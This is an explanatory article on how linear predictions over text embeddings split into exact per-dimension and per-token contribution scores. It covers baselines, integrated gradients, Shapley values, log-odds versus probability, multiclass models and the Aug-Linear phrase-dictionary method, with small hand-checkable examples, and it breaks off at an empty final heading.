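# Contribution scores in linear models over text embeddings: how a prediction is split and what the parts explain

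## How a text becomes a vector and then a prediction

A linear model multiplies each number in a list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Linear models are among the oldest ways to predict something from writing, such as whether a review is favourable or who wrote an essay, and they take little computation. The list of numbers often comes from a text embedding, a numerical summary of the text that a neural network has learned to produce. Because the model only multiplies and adds, its output splits exactly into parts, one for each number in the list or one for each word in the text. People use these parts, called contribution scores, to explain predictions, but how much the scores can explain depends on how the text was turned into numbers.

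### Tokens and their vectors

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, tokens mostly match words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring tokens. The text "slow but charming" has three tokens, two bigrams ("slow but" and "but charming") and one trigram (the whole phrase).

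The simplest way to turn tokens into numbers is to count them. A "bag of words" gives every word in the vocabulary its own column and records how often the word occurs in the text. These counts don't capture meaning, so "cake" is as far from "cookie" as from "court", as *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) points out.

Embeddings address this by representing each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Each position in the list is a dimension. One well-known method, word2vec, trains a small classifier to distinguish the words that occur near each vocabulary word, such as "apricot", from words drawn at random. Training moves the vector for "apricot" towards the one for "jam" and away from the one for "matrix". The classifier's weights are then used as the embeddings, and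 the classifier itself is no longer needed. Jurafsky and Martin say that embeddings usually have 50 to 1,000 dimensions, compared with tens of thousands for word counts, and that these dimensions have no clear interpretation. A column of word counts is easier to interpret because it corresponds to a known word, such as "pie".

Word2vec produces static vectors, meaning that a word has the same vector in every text, so the "mouse" that eats cheese and the "mouse" that moves a cursor have identical vectors. A language model, which has learned to predict words from other words in the text, can compute a contextual vector for each token from the surrounding text. BERT, an early and widely used language model, uses the words on both sides. With contextual vectors, the two kinds of mouse get different vectors, and so does the same word in two different reviews.

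### From many vectors to one

A text of n tokens now has n vectors, and a linear model needs a single vector of fixed length. The usual solution is to average the token vectors, dimension by dimension:

x = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Averaging a text's token vectors into one vector is called mean pooling. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, describe it as the standard approach for text embeddings, from older static embeddings to current encoders, which are language models used to produce vectors rather than text. Some encoders instead use the vector of one special token, which contains information from the whole text.

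The fastText classifier, described by Joulin, Grave and colleagues in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), looks up a static vector for each word or n-gram, averages these vectors and passes the average to a linear classifier. The average includes a word's vector once for each time the word occurs, as *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) explains.

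Summing omits the division by n, so the sum points in the same direction as the average but is n times as long. Repeating a review's text once doubles the sum of its static vectors but leaves their average unchanged. Summing therefore makes the prediction depend on text length, which may or may not be desirable. Averaging avoids this effect, but each token then counts for less as the text grows.

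Here is an invented example, small enough to check by hand. The vectors are static and have only two dimensions.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| slow | −1 | 1 |
| but | 0 | 1 |
| charming | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

### The score and the probability

The linear predictor takes the text's vector x and computes a score:

z = b + w·x = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … 

The predictor has one weight per dimension, collected in the vector w, and an intercept b, a constant it adds for every text. In the invented example, w = (2, −1) and b = 0. The average vector of "slow but charming" is (1, 1), so its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 0 = 1.

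In linear regression the score is already the prediction: a number of stars, say, or a price. Logistic regression is for yes-or-no outcomes, and there the score needs one more step, because it can be any number at all and a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The step is the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Solving this for z gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so the score of a logistic model is a log-odds (or "logit"). If a positive score in the example indicates a favourable review, a score of 1 means the odds of a favourable review are about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73.

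Contribution scores are parts of the model's score, which is in log-odds, rather than parts of the probability. A part of the score has no fixed value in probability, because the effect of adding one point depends on the starting score. Going from a score of 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, or 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 raises it from 0.95 to 0.98, or about 3 points.

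The choice between averaging and summing also affects the prediction. With the same weights, the summed vector (3, 3) gives a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95, which looks like a much more confident prediction from the same three words. In practice, one fits the weights to the chosen kind of vector, and weights learned from averages do not carry over to sums.

Fitting means choosing w and b so that the predictions come close to the known answers for a set of training texts. Linear regression usually minimises the squared errors, while logistic regression maximises the probability of the true labels. With hundreds of dimensions and a modest number of texts, the weights can fit accidents of the training set. The standard remedy is to penalise large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small weights. Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute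 values, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

Linear models got their reputation for being easy to interpret largely from cases where people designed the inputs. Jurafsky and Martin work through a film-review classifier with six such inputs, including the number of positive words (weight 2.5) and the number of negative words (weight −5). The weight of −5 means that each additional negative word lowers the log-odds of a positive review by five. Their example review gets a score of 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that it is positive. The arithmetic is the same for "slow but charming", but the weight of 2 on dimension 1 can't be interpreted this way until someone finds out what dimension 1 records, if it records any one thing.

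### What an average leaves out

Word order is the most obvious loss from averaging. "Charming but slow" and "slow but charming" contain the same static vectors, so they have the same average and the same score of 1, although many readers would take "charming but slow" as the less favorable review. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) makes the general point using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that nothing computed from the average can carry more information about a text's author than the full set of token vectors does. Its example is two passages that use the same function words (words like "the" and "of") equally often but in different orders, which averaging makes indistinguishable. Strictly, averaging has this effect only on static vectors. Contextual vectors depend on each word's position, so reordering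 the words will generally change the average too.

An average also hides how much the token vectors differed from one another. Three tokens that each had the vector (1, 1) would give the same average as "slow but charming", so the linear predictor could not tell a text of three mildly pleasant words from one that mixes a complaint with strong praise. Hara and colleagues tested real encoders for this problem with a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar averages but differently spread token vectors. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, it averaged 0.396 for BERT and only 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder built from BERT by further training that pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Most of the other encoders they retested after such training also improved, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, worse than the 0.242 of the model it started from. They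 attribute the improvement to token vectors that are close together within each text, which leaves little variation for the average to hide. This is good evidence that averaging does less damage in modern encoders than the formula suggests, at least for the kind of loss they measured.

Then there are interactions, where the effect of one word depends on another. Over averaged static vectors, "not" pushes the score in the same direction whether the next word is "good" or "bad". Giving each n-gram its own vector repairs part of this, since "not good" can then have a vector unrelated to those of "not" and "good". When Joulin and colleagues added bigrams to fastText, accuracy rose on all eight of their main test sets, by between 0.3 points (questions from Yahoo Answers) and 4.4 points (Amazon reviews). But a bigram only sees neighbours. In "not, for all its expensive scenery, a good film", the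 negation is far out of its reach, and longer n-grams soon become unmanageable: Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, note that a vocabulary of just 10,000 tokens allows 10¹² different trigrams. (Their own method runs each phrase through a language model separately and sums the results.)

Contextual vectors can handle distant words better. The encoder can adjust the vector for "good" to reflect the "not" before the vectors are averaged, and a linear predictor can then use that information. The interaction between the two words still occurs, but inside the encoder, so it cannot be read from the weights w.

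Averaging also loses information when a text is long. It weights each sentence by its share of the tokens, and *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that this inevitably dilutes the meaning of a text with many sentences. If one sentence is enough to determine the correct prediction for a report of fifty sentences of similar length, that sentence supplies about a fiftieth of the vector.

### Three questions about one score

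If someone asks why the linear predictor gave "slow but charming" a score of 1, there are at least three things they might want to know.

**Why did the linear predictor give this score?** The formula and the numbers that went into it fully answer this question. In the invented example, those numbers are the vectors, the weights and the intercept, and the arithmetic explains the score completely even if the predictor predicts poorly.

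Working out how a change to the text would affect the prediction requires the steps that produced x as well as the weights. If an editor cuts "slow", the remaining vectors are averaged with a new divisor, and with contextual vectors the encoder may also give "but" and "charming" different vectors. It is harder still to work out the effect on something outside the predictor, for instance whether the edited review would sell more tickets. Jurafsky and Martin warn that anyone using logistic regression to study such effects has to control for confounds, which are other factors that may influence the outcome, such as a film's genre or the length of the review.

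A studied model is a separate system, usually a language model, whose behaviour the linear predictor forecasts. Suppose a researcher shows a chatbot a thousand film reviews, notes each time whether it recommends the film, and fits a logistic model to embeddings of the reviews. A score of 1 then means a forecast probability of 0.73 that the chatbot will recommend the film. The forecast could be right nearly every time even if the predictor and the chatbot share no step of computation, so explaining the forecast does not by itself explain why the chatbot behaved as it did.

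The distance looks smaller when the vectors come from inside the studied model. A linear predictor fitted to a language model's internal vectors is called a probe. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, describe linear probes as tests of what information is present in those vectors, but one of their experiments shows that a probe can fail even when the information is present. They trained a small network to do division in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), using a nonlinear component to compute the answer from the network's internal vectors. The network reached about 95% accuracy. In runs where it had not found a particular circular arrangement of the numbers, a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%, because the answer was present in a form that a weighted sum could not extract.

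A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the information, but the network may not use it. Saurez and colleagues therefore distinguish measurement, which is what a probe does, from intervention, where a researcher shifts the internal vectors along some direction and checks whether the model's output changes.

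## Splitting one prediction by dimension and by token

The linear predictor gave "slow but charming" a score of 1. That score is the sum of several products, one for each combination of a token and a dimension. We can explain the score in two ways, by adding up the products for each dimension or for each token.

### The two-way table

Write eₜⱼ for the value of dimension j in the vector of token t. The text's value in dimension j is the average of these over the n tokens, so the score is

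z = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ = b + Σⱼ Σₜ wⱼeₜⱼ / n

where Σ means "add up over". Nothing here is an approximation, because multiplying an average by a weight gives the same result as multiplying each term first and averaging afterwards.

Each term wⱼeₜⱼ / n fills one cell of a table. For example, "slow" has the value −1 in dimension 1, the weight for that dimension is 2, and the text has three tokens, so its cell for dimension 1 is 2 × (−1) / 3 = −2/3.

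| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Token contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| but | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| charming | +8/3 | −1/3 | +7/3 |
| Dimension contribution | +2 | −1 | 1 |

Each column total is a dimension contribution, wⱼxⱼ. Each row total is a token contribution, the part of the score that comes from one token's vector over all dimensions. Each set of totals adds up to z − b, which is the whole score, 1, because the intercept b is 0 here. A row and a column share one cell, so adding a token contribution to a dimension contribution would count that cell twice.

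The totals can hide a lot of cancellation. Dimension 1's total of +2, for example, is 8/3 from "charming" minus 2/3 from "slow". Real tables are also much larger. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) sorted newsgroup posts by topic using up to 400 words per post and 300 dimensions per word, or up to 120,000 cells for one prediction. They added up each word's cells to get one score per word. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) does the same.

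Their classifier was a neural network with nonlinear steps, so they needed the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the score back to individual cells. A linear predictor needs only the multiplication above. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (2017) describes this multiplication as the special case of those rules for a one-layer network.

There is some evidence that the cells contain useful information that the word totals lose. Arras and colleagues built a summary vector for each post by weighting its word vectors with the scores, then plotted the summaries in two dimensions. Posts on the same topic formed tighter, better separated groups when each cell had its own weight than when every dimension of a word's vector had the word's total as its weight.

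### Compared with what?

A dimension contribution of +2 means that the score would be 2 points lower if x₁ were 0 and nothing else changed. This comparison with zero makes sense for word counts, because a count of zero means that the word is absent. In an embedding, zero is just a point on the axis, and ordinary texts may all lie well to one side of it.

The usual alternative is to compare the text with an average one. The centred contribution of dimension j is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the average of that dimension over a reference set of texts. Suppose the average vector of a large set of film reviews is (0.5, 2). The centred contributions of "slow but charming" are then

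- dimension 1: 2 × (1 − 0.5) = +1
- dimension 2: −1 × (1 − 2) = +1

Dimension 2's contribution has changed from −1 to +1, although the text and the predictor are the same. The dimension's weight is negative, so any positive value lowers the score compared with a value of zero. But this text has a lower value on dimension 2 than most reviews do, which raises its score compared with theirs.

The centred contributions add up to 2 because the average review scores 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, and "slow but charming" is 2 points above that. In general,

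z = (b + w·μ) + Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

The constant in brackets must be the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) call the base value. Their paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the SHAP method and gives the same centred formula for linear models, but it prints the constant as b alone. With that constant, the parts in the example would add up to 2 instead of 1.

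Sign changes like the one in dimension 2 are also common with more complicated models. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for splitting predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite work in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs for most features of the same input. They consider this a failure only if a researcher doesn't report the baseline or presents one baseline's result as the only possible one. This seems right, since the two baselines are used to answer different questions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, phrase the question for the centred version as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. In the example, the raw contributions explain why the score is 1 rather than 0, and the centred ones explain why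 it is 1 rather than −1.

Centring also gives different credit to inputs with the same value and weight if their averages differ. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a function that adds two inputs, each either 1 or 2. When both are 2, the input that is more often 2 gets less credit because it is closer to its average. Some researchers had called this unfair to that input. Janzing and colleagues defend it, arguing that an input exactly at its average does not help explain why a prediction is unusual.

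Tokens can be centred in the same way, by subtracting the reference average from each token's vector: w·(eₜ − μ) / n. This gives −2/3 for "slow", 0 for "but" and +8/3 for "charming". Centring adds the same 1/3 to every token's contribution, so the choice of baseline can change a token's sign but not the order of the tokens within a text. It can change the order of the dimensions, because each dimension has its own shift (here −1 for dimension 1 and +2 for dimension 2).

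The choice of baseline does not change the difference between two texts' contributions. Suppose another review has the vector (2, 3). It also scores 1, but its raw contributions are +4 and −3, while its centred ones are +3 and −1. With either set, it gets 2 points more than "slow but charming" from dimension 1 and 2 points less from dimension 2. Lemaire and Clérot (2026) prove the same result for the naive Bayes classifier, whose log-odds are also a sum of one term per variable, in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*. Centring shifts each variable's term by the same amount in every case, so the differences between cases don't change.

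To compute contributions for a single text, someone has to choose a baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) recommend an all-zero embedding for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero a reasonable stand-in for "no information". They concede that no real text has this vector. An average has a similar problem, since there may be no review with the vector (0.5, 2), and Kumar and colleagues point out that the average prediction may not be one anybody would expect. For dimension contributions, the average still looks like the better choice because it at least has a known relation to real texts. But the average depends on which texts are in the reference set, so film reviews and all of Wikipedia would give different contributions for the same review.

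### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Two well-known methods for dividing up the predictions of complicated models give exactly the centred contributions when the model is linear.

**Integrated gradients**, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. At each point on the line, it measures the slope of the score in each dimension, meaning how fast the score rises as that dimension increases. A dimension's share is its average slope along the line multiplied by its change from baseline to input. In a linear model, the slope is the dimension's weight at every point. Dimension 1 has a weight of 2 and moves from 0.5 to 1, so its share is 2 × 0.5 = +1.

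**Shapley values** come from a 1953 method for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. To split a prediction, the method starts at the baseline and switches the dimensions to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. The change may depend on which dimensions have already switched, so a dimension's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

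Two dimensions can be switched in only two orders. The average review, (0.5, 2), scores −1. Switching dimension 1 first gives (1, 2), which scores 0, and then switching dimension 2 gives (1, 1), which scores 1. Switching dimension 2 first gives (0.5, 1), which also scores 0, and then switching dimension 1 raises the score to 1. Each dimension adds 1 point in either order, so its average contribution is also 1. Kumar and colleagues derive the general result that in a linear model, switching dimension j changes the score by wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), regardless of which dimensions have already been switched.

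This also works with a whole set of reference texts in place of a single baseline vector, because the average of a linear model's scores equals the score of the average vector, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note. (When inputs are correlated, there is a rival definition of Shapley values that gives different results even for linear models.)

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree when the function is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, so only it affects the output. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because they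 average over the two orders in which the numbers can switch from baseline to input, and whichever switches last produces the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues favour integrated gradients for other reasons, but they call the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

Users of a linear predictor therefore don't have to debate which method to use, but they still have to choose a baseline. Kumar and colleagues argue against Shapley values as a general measure of importance, but accept that these values match common intuition for additive models. Janzing and colleagues use the linear formula to test Shapley software, comparing its output with the known correct contributions.

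### Choices that change the parts

Several decisions that look like routine data preparation also affect the contributions. The table applies the same weights, (2, −1), to "slow but charming" in four ways.

| | slow | but | charming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.00 | −0.33 | +2.33 | 1.00 |
| Average, centred | −0.67 | 0.00 | +2.67 | 2.00 |
| Sum | −3.00 | −1.00 | +7.00 | 3.00 |
| Average, scaled to length 1 | −0.71 | −0.24 | +1.65 | 0.71 |

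With a sum of static vectors, "charming" contributes 7 points in every text. With an average, it contributes 2.33 points in a text of three words and 0.07 in a text of a hundred. Averaging divides every contribution in a text by the text's length, so the proportions within that text stay the same, but contributions from texts of different lengths are scaled differently. Ranking words by their averaged contributions over many reviews therefore partly ranks them by how short those reviews are.

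Weights alone are a poor guide to importance unless the dimensions have comparable scales. If we multiply dimension 1 by ten in every text and divide its weight by ten to compensate, the weight falls from 2 to 0.2, but the contribution is still +2.

Shifting a coordinate, unlike stretching it, changes the raw contributions. Subtracting 2 from dimension 2 in every text, and lowering the intercept by 2 to keep the predictions the same, turns that dimension's raw contribution from −1 into +1. Centred contributions stay the same when one shifts or stretches a coordinate, as long as one changes the baseline in the same way and adjusts the model to match. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance. Rotating the axes, however, does change centred contributions. Many people standardise their data before fitting, by subtracting each dimension's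 average and dividing by its spread. The raw contributions are then already centred on the training set.

All this assumes that the weights compensate exactly for the new scale. They generally won't if one refits the predictor with a ridge or lasso penalty. After a dimension is multiplied by ten, a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a weight of 2 had before, but the penalty on it is much smaller. The new predictor will therefore tend to rely more on that dimension, and the contributions will change because the predictor itself has changed.

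**Scaling the vector to unit length.** Many pipelines divide each text vector by its length. Arras and colleagues did this with the word-count vectors they gave to a linear classifier. The average vector (1, 1) has length √2, or about 1.41, and dividing by it shrinks every part by that factor. The sum (3, 3) scales to the same unit vector, so summing and averaging then give the same result.

The drawback is that each token's part now depends on all the other tokens. If we replace "but" with an invented word whose vector is (0, −2), the average becomes (1, 0), which already has length 1, and the contribution of "charming" rises from 1.65 to 2.33, even though its vector, the weights and the number of tokens are unchanged. The parts still add up exactly to the score, but the score is no longer a linear function of the token vectors. Integrated gradients and Shapley values still give the same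 contributions for the dimensions of the scaled vector, which the linear predictor takes as input, but they may give different contributions for the tokens.

The simplest way to handle the intercept b is to report it separately, as the score of a text whose vector is all zeros. Arras and colleagues instead divided it equally among the non-zero entries of the vector, so that the parts would add up to the full score. With averaged embeddings, the equivalent is to divide it equally among the tokens. If b were −3 instead of 0, each of the three tokens would get an extra −1, and "charming" would drop from +2.33 to +1.33. Even a token with an all-zero vector would appear to count against the review, and more strongly in a shorter text. There is little reason to divide the intercept this way, since it is the same for every text and dividing it adds no information about any of the words.

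### Log-odds and probability

The parts of a logistic model's score add up in log-odds but not in probability, because each part's effect on the probability depends on the starting score. Removing dimension 2's contribution of −1 raises the probability for "slow but charming" from 0.73 to 0.88, but the same change for a text with a score of 4 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993.

Each part does have a fixed effect on the odds, because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. Dimension 1's +2 multiplies the odds of a favourable review by e², about 7.4, and dimension 2's −1 multiplies them by about 0.37. If the odds start even, they become 7.4 × 0.37, or about 2.7 to 1.

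The choice between log-odds and probability matters most when a model is very confident. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) describes two cues that support the same answer. Removing one can cut the log-odds of that answer sharply, from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Someone who measured importance by the change in probability would conclude that the cue hardly mattered.

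One can still divide the probability, but the two methods that agreed above may then give different results. With a zero baseline, the probability for "slow but charming" rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so there are 23 percentage points to divide.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, either method | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability, integrated gradients | +46 points | −23 points | 23 points |
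| Probability, Shapley values | +42 points | −19 points | 23 points |

Integrated gradients splits the probability in the same proportions as the log-odds, because at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the sigmoid changes all the slopes by the same factor. Shapley values do not keep these proportions, because they average each dimension's contribution over the possible orders of switching, and the contribution depends on the order. Dimension 1 adds 38 points if it is switched first and 46 if it is switched second.

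Converting contributions from log-odds to probability can change how dimensions rank over many predictions, even when it keeps their proportions within each prediction. The conversion factor is different for each text, so a dimension that matters mostly in very confident predictions will fall in the ranking. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows this for a tree-based model, where rescaling the log-odds contributions into probability changed the order of the most important features.

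The baseline has the same difficulty. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average of the log-odds, and gives the example of a model whose score is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a score of 1.05. In a case like this, a report that compares a text with "the average prediction" leaves nearly one point of log-odds unexplained.

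A reasonable argument for explaining the probability instead of the log-odds is that people usually care about the probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) favours explaining the probability because equal changes in log-odds do not change it equally. Someone deciding how much to bet on a review being favourable may not care about a cue that moves the probability from 0.982 to 0.993. The argument is weaker for a yes-or-no decision, because any cut-off in probability has an exact counterpart in log-odds. A probability cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, and the contributions show how the text came to score 1 point above it.

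Outside linear models, log-odds have no guaranteed advantage over probabilities. Delaunay compared the two on seven language models built to return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, using approximate Shapley values for words. On natural text, explaining the log-odds was not consistently better than explaining the probability. In tests with planted rules, where the correct explanation was known, log-odds did better at detecting that either of two cues was sufficient when the model was very confident, but worse at detecting that both were necessary. Unlike these language models, which need not add up evidence on any scale, a logistic model adds its contributions in log-odds by construction, so they should be reported in log-odds.

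### More than two classes

A predictor that chooses among several classes usually has a weight vector and an intercept for each class. It computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Suppose a model classifies reviews as favourable, mixed or unfavourable, using weights of (2, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1) and no intercepts. The average vector for "Slow but charming" is (1, 1), so its scores are 1, 0 and 0, and its predicted probability of being favourable is 0.58.

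The contributions of +2 and −1 to "favourable" are partly arbitrary, because different weights can give the same predictions. Suppose we add (−3, 2) to the weights of all three classes. For any given text, every class score changes by the same amount, which the softmax cancels out, so the probabilities stay the same. But the weights for "favourable" are now (−1, 1), and both of its contributions have changed sign.

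The reviews determine only the differences between classes. "Favourable" minus "mixed" is +2 for dimension 1 and −1 for dimension 2 with either set of weights, and "favourable" minus "unfavourable" is +3 and −2. These differences add up to the log-odds of one class against the other, and they can be split by token as before. An explanation therefore has to name the alternative, such as why the prediction is favourable rather than mixed. A ridge penalty on the weights selects the equivalent set in which each dimension's weights add up to zero across the classes. This makes the reported numbers reproducible, but the choice comes from the penalty and not from the reviews.

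Delaunay objects that picking one class as the reference is arbitrary, and instead explains the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others together. For a softmax predictor, the log-odds of "favourable" against the rest are z₁ − ln(exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)). This is not a linear function of the text vector, so the exact split no longer applies and one must again choose between integrated gradients and Shapley values.

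Another way is to fit a separate yes-or-no predictor for each class, as Arras and colleagues did with their linear classifier for newsgroup posts. Each predictor's scores split exactly, giving every class its own set of contributions, and adding the same vector to all the predictors' weights would change the predictions. Lemaire and Clérot take a similar approach with naive Bayes. They advise against combining a variable's contributions into one number by adding up their absolute values, because that hides which classes the variable supports and which it counts against.

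## Phrase scores when each phrase is embedded separately

With summed static vectors, "good" has the same score in every text, even after "not". Contextual vectors can reflect the "not", but they change with the rest of the text. One compromise is to give the language model short phrases, one at a time. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, do this with a method they call Aug-Linear. Their preprint calls it Aug-GAM, and an earlier version was *Emb-GAM*. (A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up one term per input.)

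### From phrases to a dictionary

The method has four steps:

1. Split the text into whole words and list its n-grams. Cross-validation, which compares settings on held-back training texts, determines how long the n-grams should be.
2. Feed each n-gram to a language model by itself and average the resulting token vectors into one vector, φ. Singh and colleagues mostly used BERT.
3. Add up the vectors of all the n-grams in the text.
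4. Fit one weight vector w and an intercept b to these sums, with a ridge penalty.

For a text with phrases p₁ to pₘ, the score is

z = b + w·(φ(p₁) + … + φ(pₘ)) = b + w·φ(p₁) + … + w·φ(pₘ)

BERT embeds "not good" as a unit, separately from the rest of the text, so its vector is the same in every text and w·φ("not good") is a fixed number. Because the method sums the vectors instead of averaging them, the phrase adds that number to the score of every text that contains it.

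After fitting the weights, one can compute w·φ for every phrase in the training texts and store the results in a dictionary. A prediction then only requires looking up the phrases and adding their scores. Here is an invented dictionary with three entries:

| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| not | −0.5 |
| good | +2 |
| not good | −3 |

With an intercept of 0, the text "not good" scores −0.5 + 2 − 3 = −1.5.

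The fit needs only one weight per embedding dimension (768 for the standard BERT), however many phrases there are. A bag of n-grams needs one per phrase, and the training data of SST2, a set of labelled film-review texts, contains 108,800 different trigrams. Most phrases are also rare. In a set of sentences from financial news that Singh and colleagues used, 91% of the trigrams occur only once, so there is very little evidence for estimating each weight in a bag of n-grams.

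Aug-Linear can also score phrases that never occurred in training, by running them through BERT and multiplying the resulting vector by w. If "hardly good" gets a vector close to that of "not good", it will get a similar score. A bag of n-grams usually gives a new phrase a score of zero. Scoring new phrases with Aug-Linear requires BERT, so someone who has kept only the dictionary can't do it.

### Accuracy

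Singh and colleagues tested Aug-Linear on four datasets. Their main results use versions of BERT that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of the task. Their preprint also gives results for BERT without fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | SST2 | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of n-grams | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
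| Aug-Linear, BERT without fine-tuning | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 |
| Aug-Linear, fine-tuned BERT | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT reading the whole text | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

On SST2, Aug-Linear closed 4.1 points of the 9.6-point gap between a bag of n-grams and fine-tuned BERT. It improved with longer n-grams, while the simpler methods levelled off or got worse. It also beat GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model that scored 58.4% on SST2 without training for the task, but models of that generation are long out of date.

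Aug-Linear's mistakes are concentrated in the texts where it is least confident. When Singh and colleagues used it for the half of the texts where it was most confident and a fine-tuned BERT model for the rest, average accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT for all of them.

Without fine-tuning, Aug-Linear does no better than a bag of n-grams on SST2 and does 22 points worse on tweets. It keeps a clear lead only on Rotten Tomatoes, and that lead is about half as large as with fine-tuning. So most of the method's advantage seems to come from information about the labels that fine-tuning put into the embeddings.

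Instructor, an embedding model that takes a written prompt for each dataset, reached 84.7% on SST2 even without fine-tuning. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, is reported to score 86.8% without fine-tuning and 81.7% with it. These two figures contradict Singh and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning helps considerably, so they may have been swapped.

### Is the model fully transparent?

Singh and colleagues describe Aug-Linear as "fully transparent". They also argue that its coefficients describe how the model reached its prediction more faithfully than the scores from SHAP or LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple one around a single input. They are right about the step from phrases to prediction, because anyone with the dictionary can check it by hand.

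But the dictionary doesn't explain why a phrase has the score it does. The negative score for "not very" is a sum of 768 products, one for each unlabelled dimension of a vector produced by a network with about 110 million parameters. Since that network had already been trained to classify sentiment, its vector for "not very" probably already encodes the phrase's sentiment as the network classifies it, and w extracts that classification. To a large extent, then, the dictionary lists how an opaque model classifies short phrases.

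Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that language models can put label information into their embeddings. The four steps of their method do not modify the language model, as they write, but for the main experiments they downloaded versions of BERT that other people had already fine-tuned.

*Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) sets a stricter standard for transparency. It argues that an interpretable predictor needs an interpretable representation as well as an interpretable model, so a linear layer on top of embeddings is not enough. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) list sparse linear models among the models usually regarded as inherently explainable, because their workings are fairly easy to trace, but note that which models belong in this group is open to debate. Aug-Linear gives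 each text a short list of scores, but the whole dictionary can have over 100,000 entries.

An auditor who wants to correct the model can search the dictionary, find that an actor's name has a large positive score, and set that score to zero. But the auditor can't learn from the dictionary why the name got that score, or which phrases outside the training data would get a similar one.

A more recent method, described in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), uses a language model to build the predictor but leaves less of the predictor unexplained. The language model writes short programs, such as a search pattern for certain wording. Each program is a rule that either applies to a text or doesn't, and the score is a constant plus the weights of the rules that apply. As with Aug-Linear, predictions don't require the language model.

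The difference is that a reader can see what each rule looks for and where its weight came from. The weight is half the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative training examples the rule covers, with examples that earlier rules handled badly counting more. On five datasets of spam and customer reviews, these rules made fewer errors than the best of the older rule and tree learners that Kumar, Cohen and Cohen tested. It is still unclear why the language model proposed one rule and not another, but a reader can understand what a rule does without knowing that.

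### Overlapping phrases

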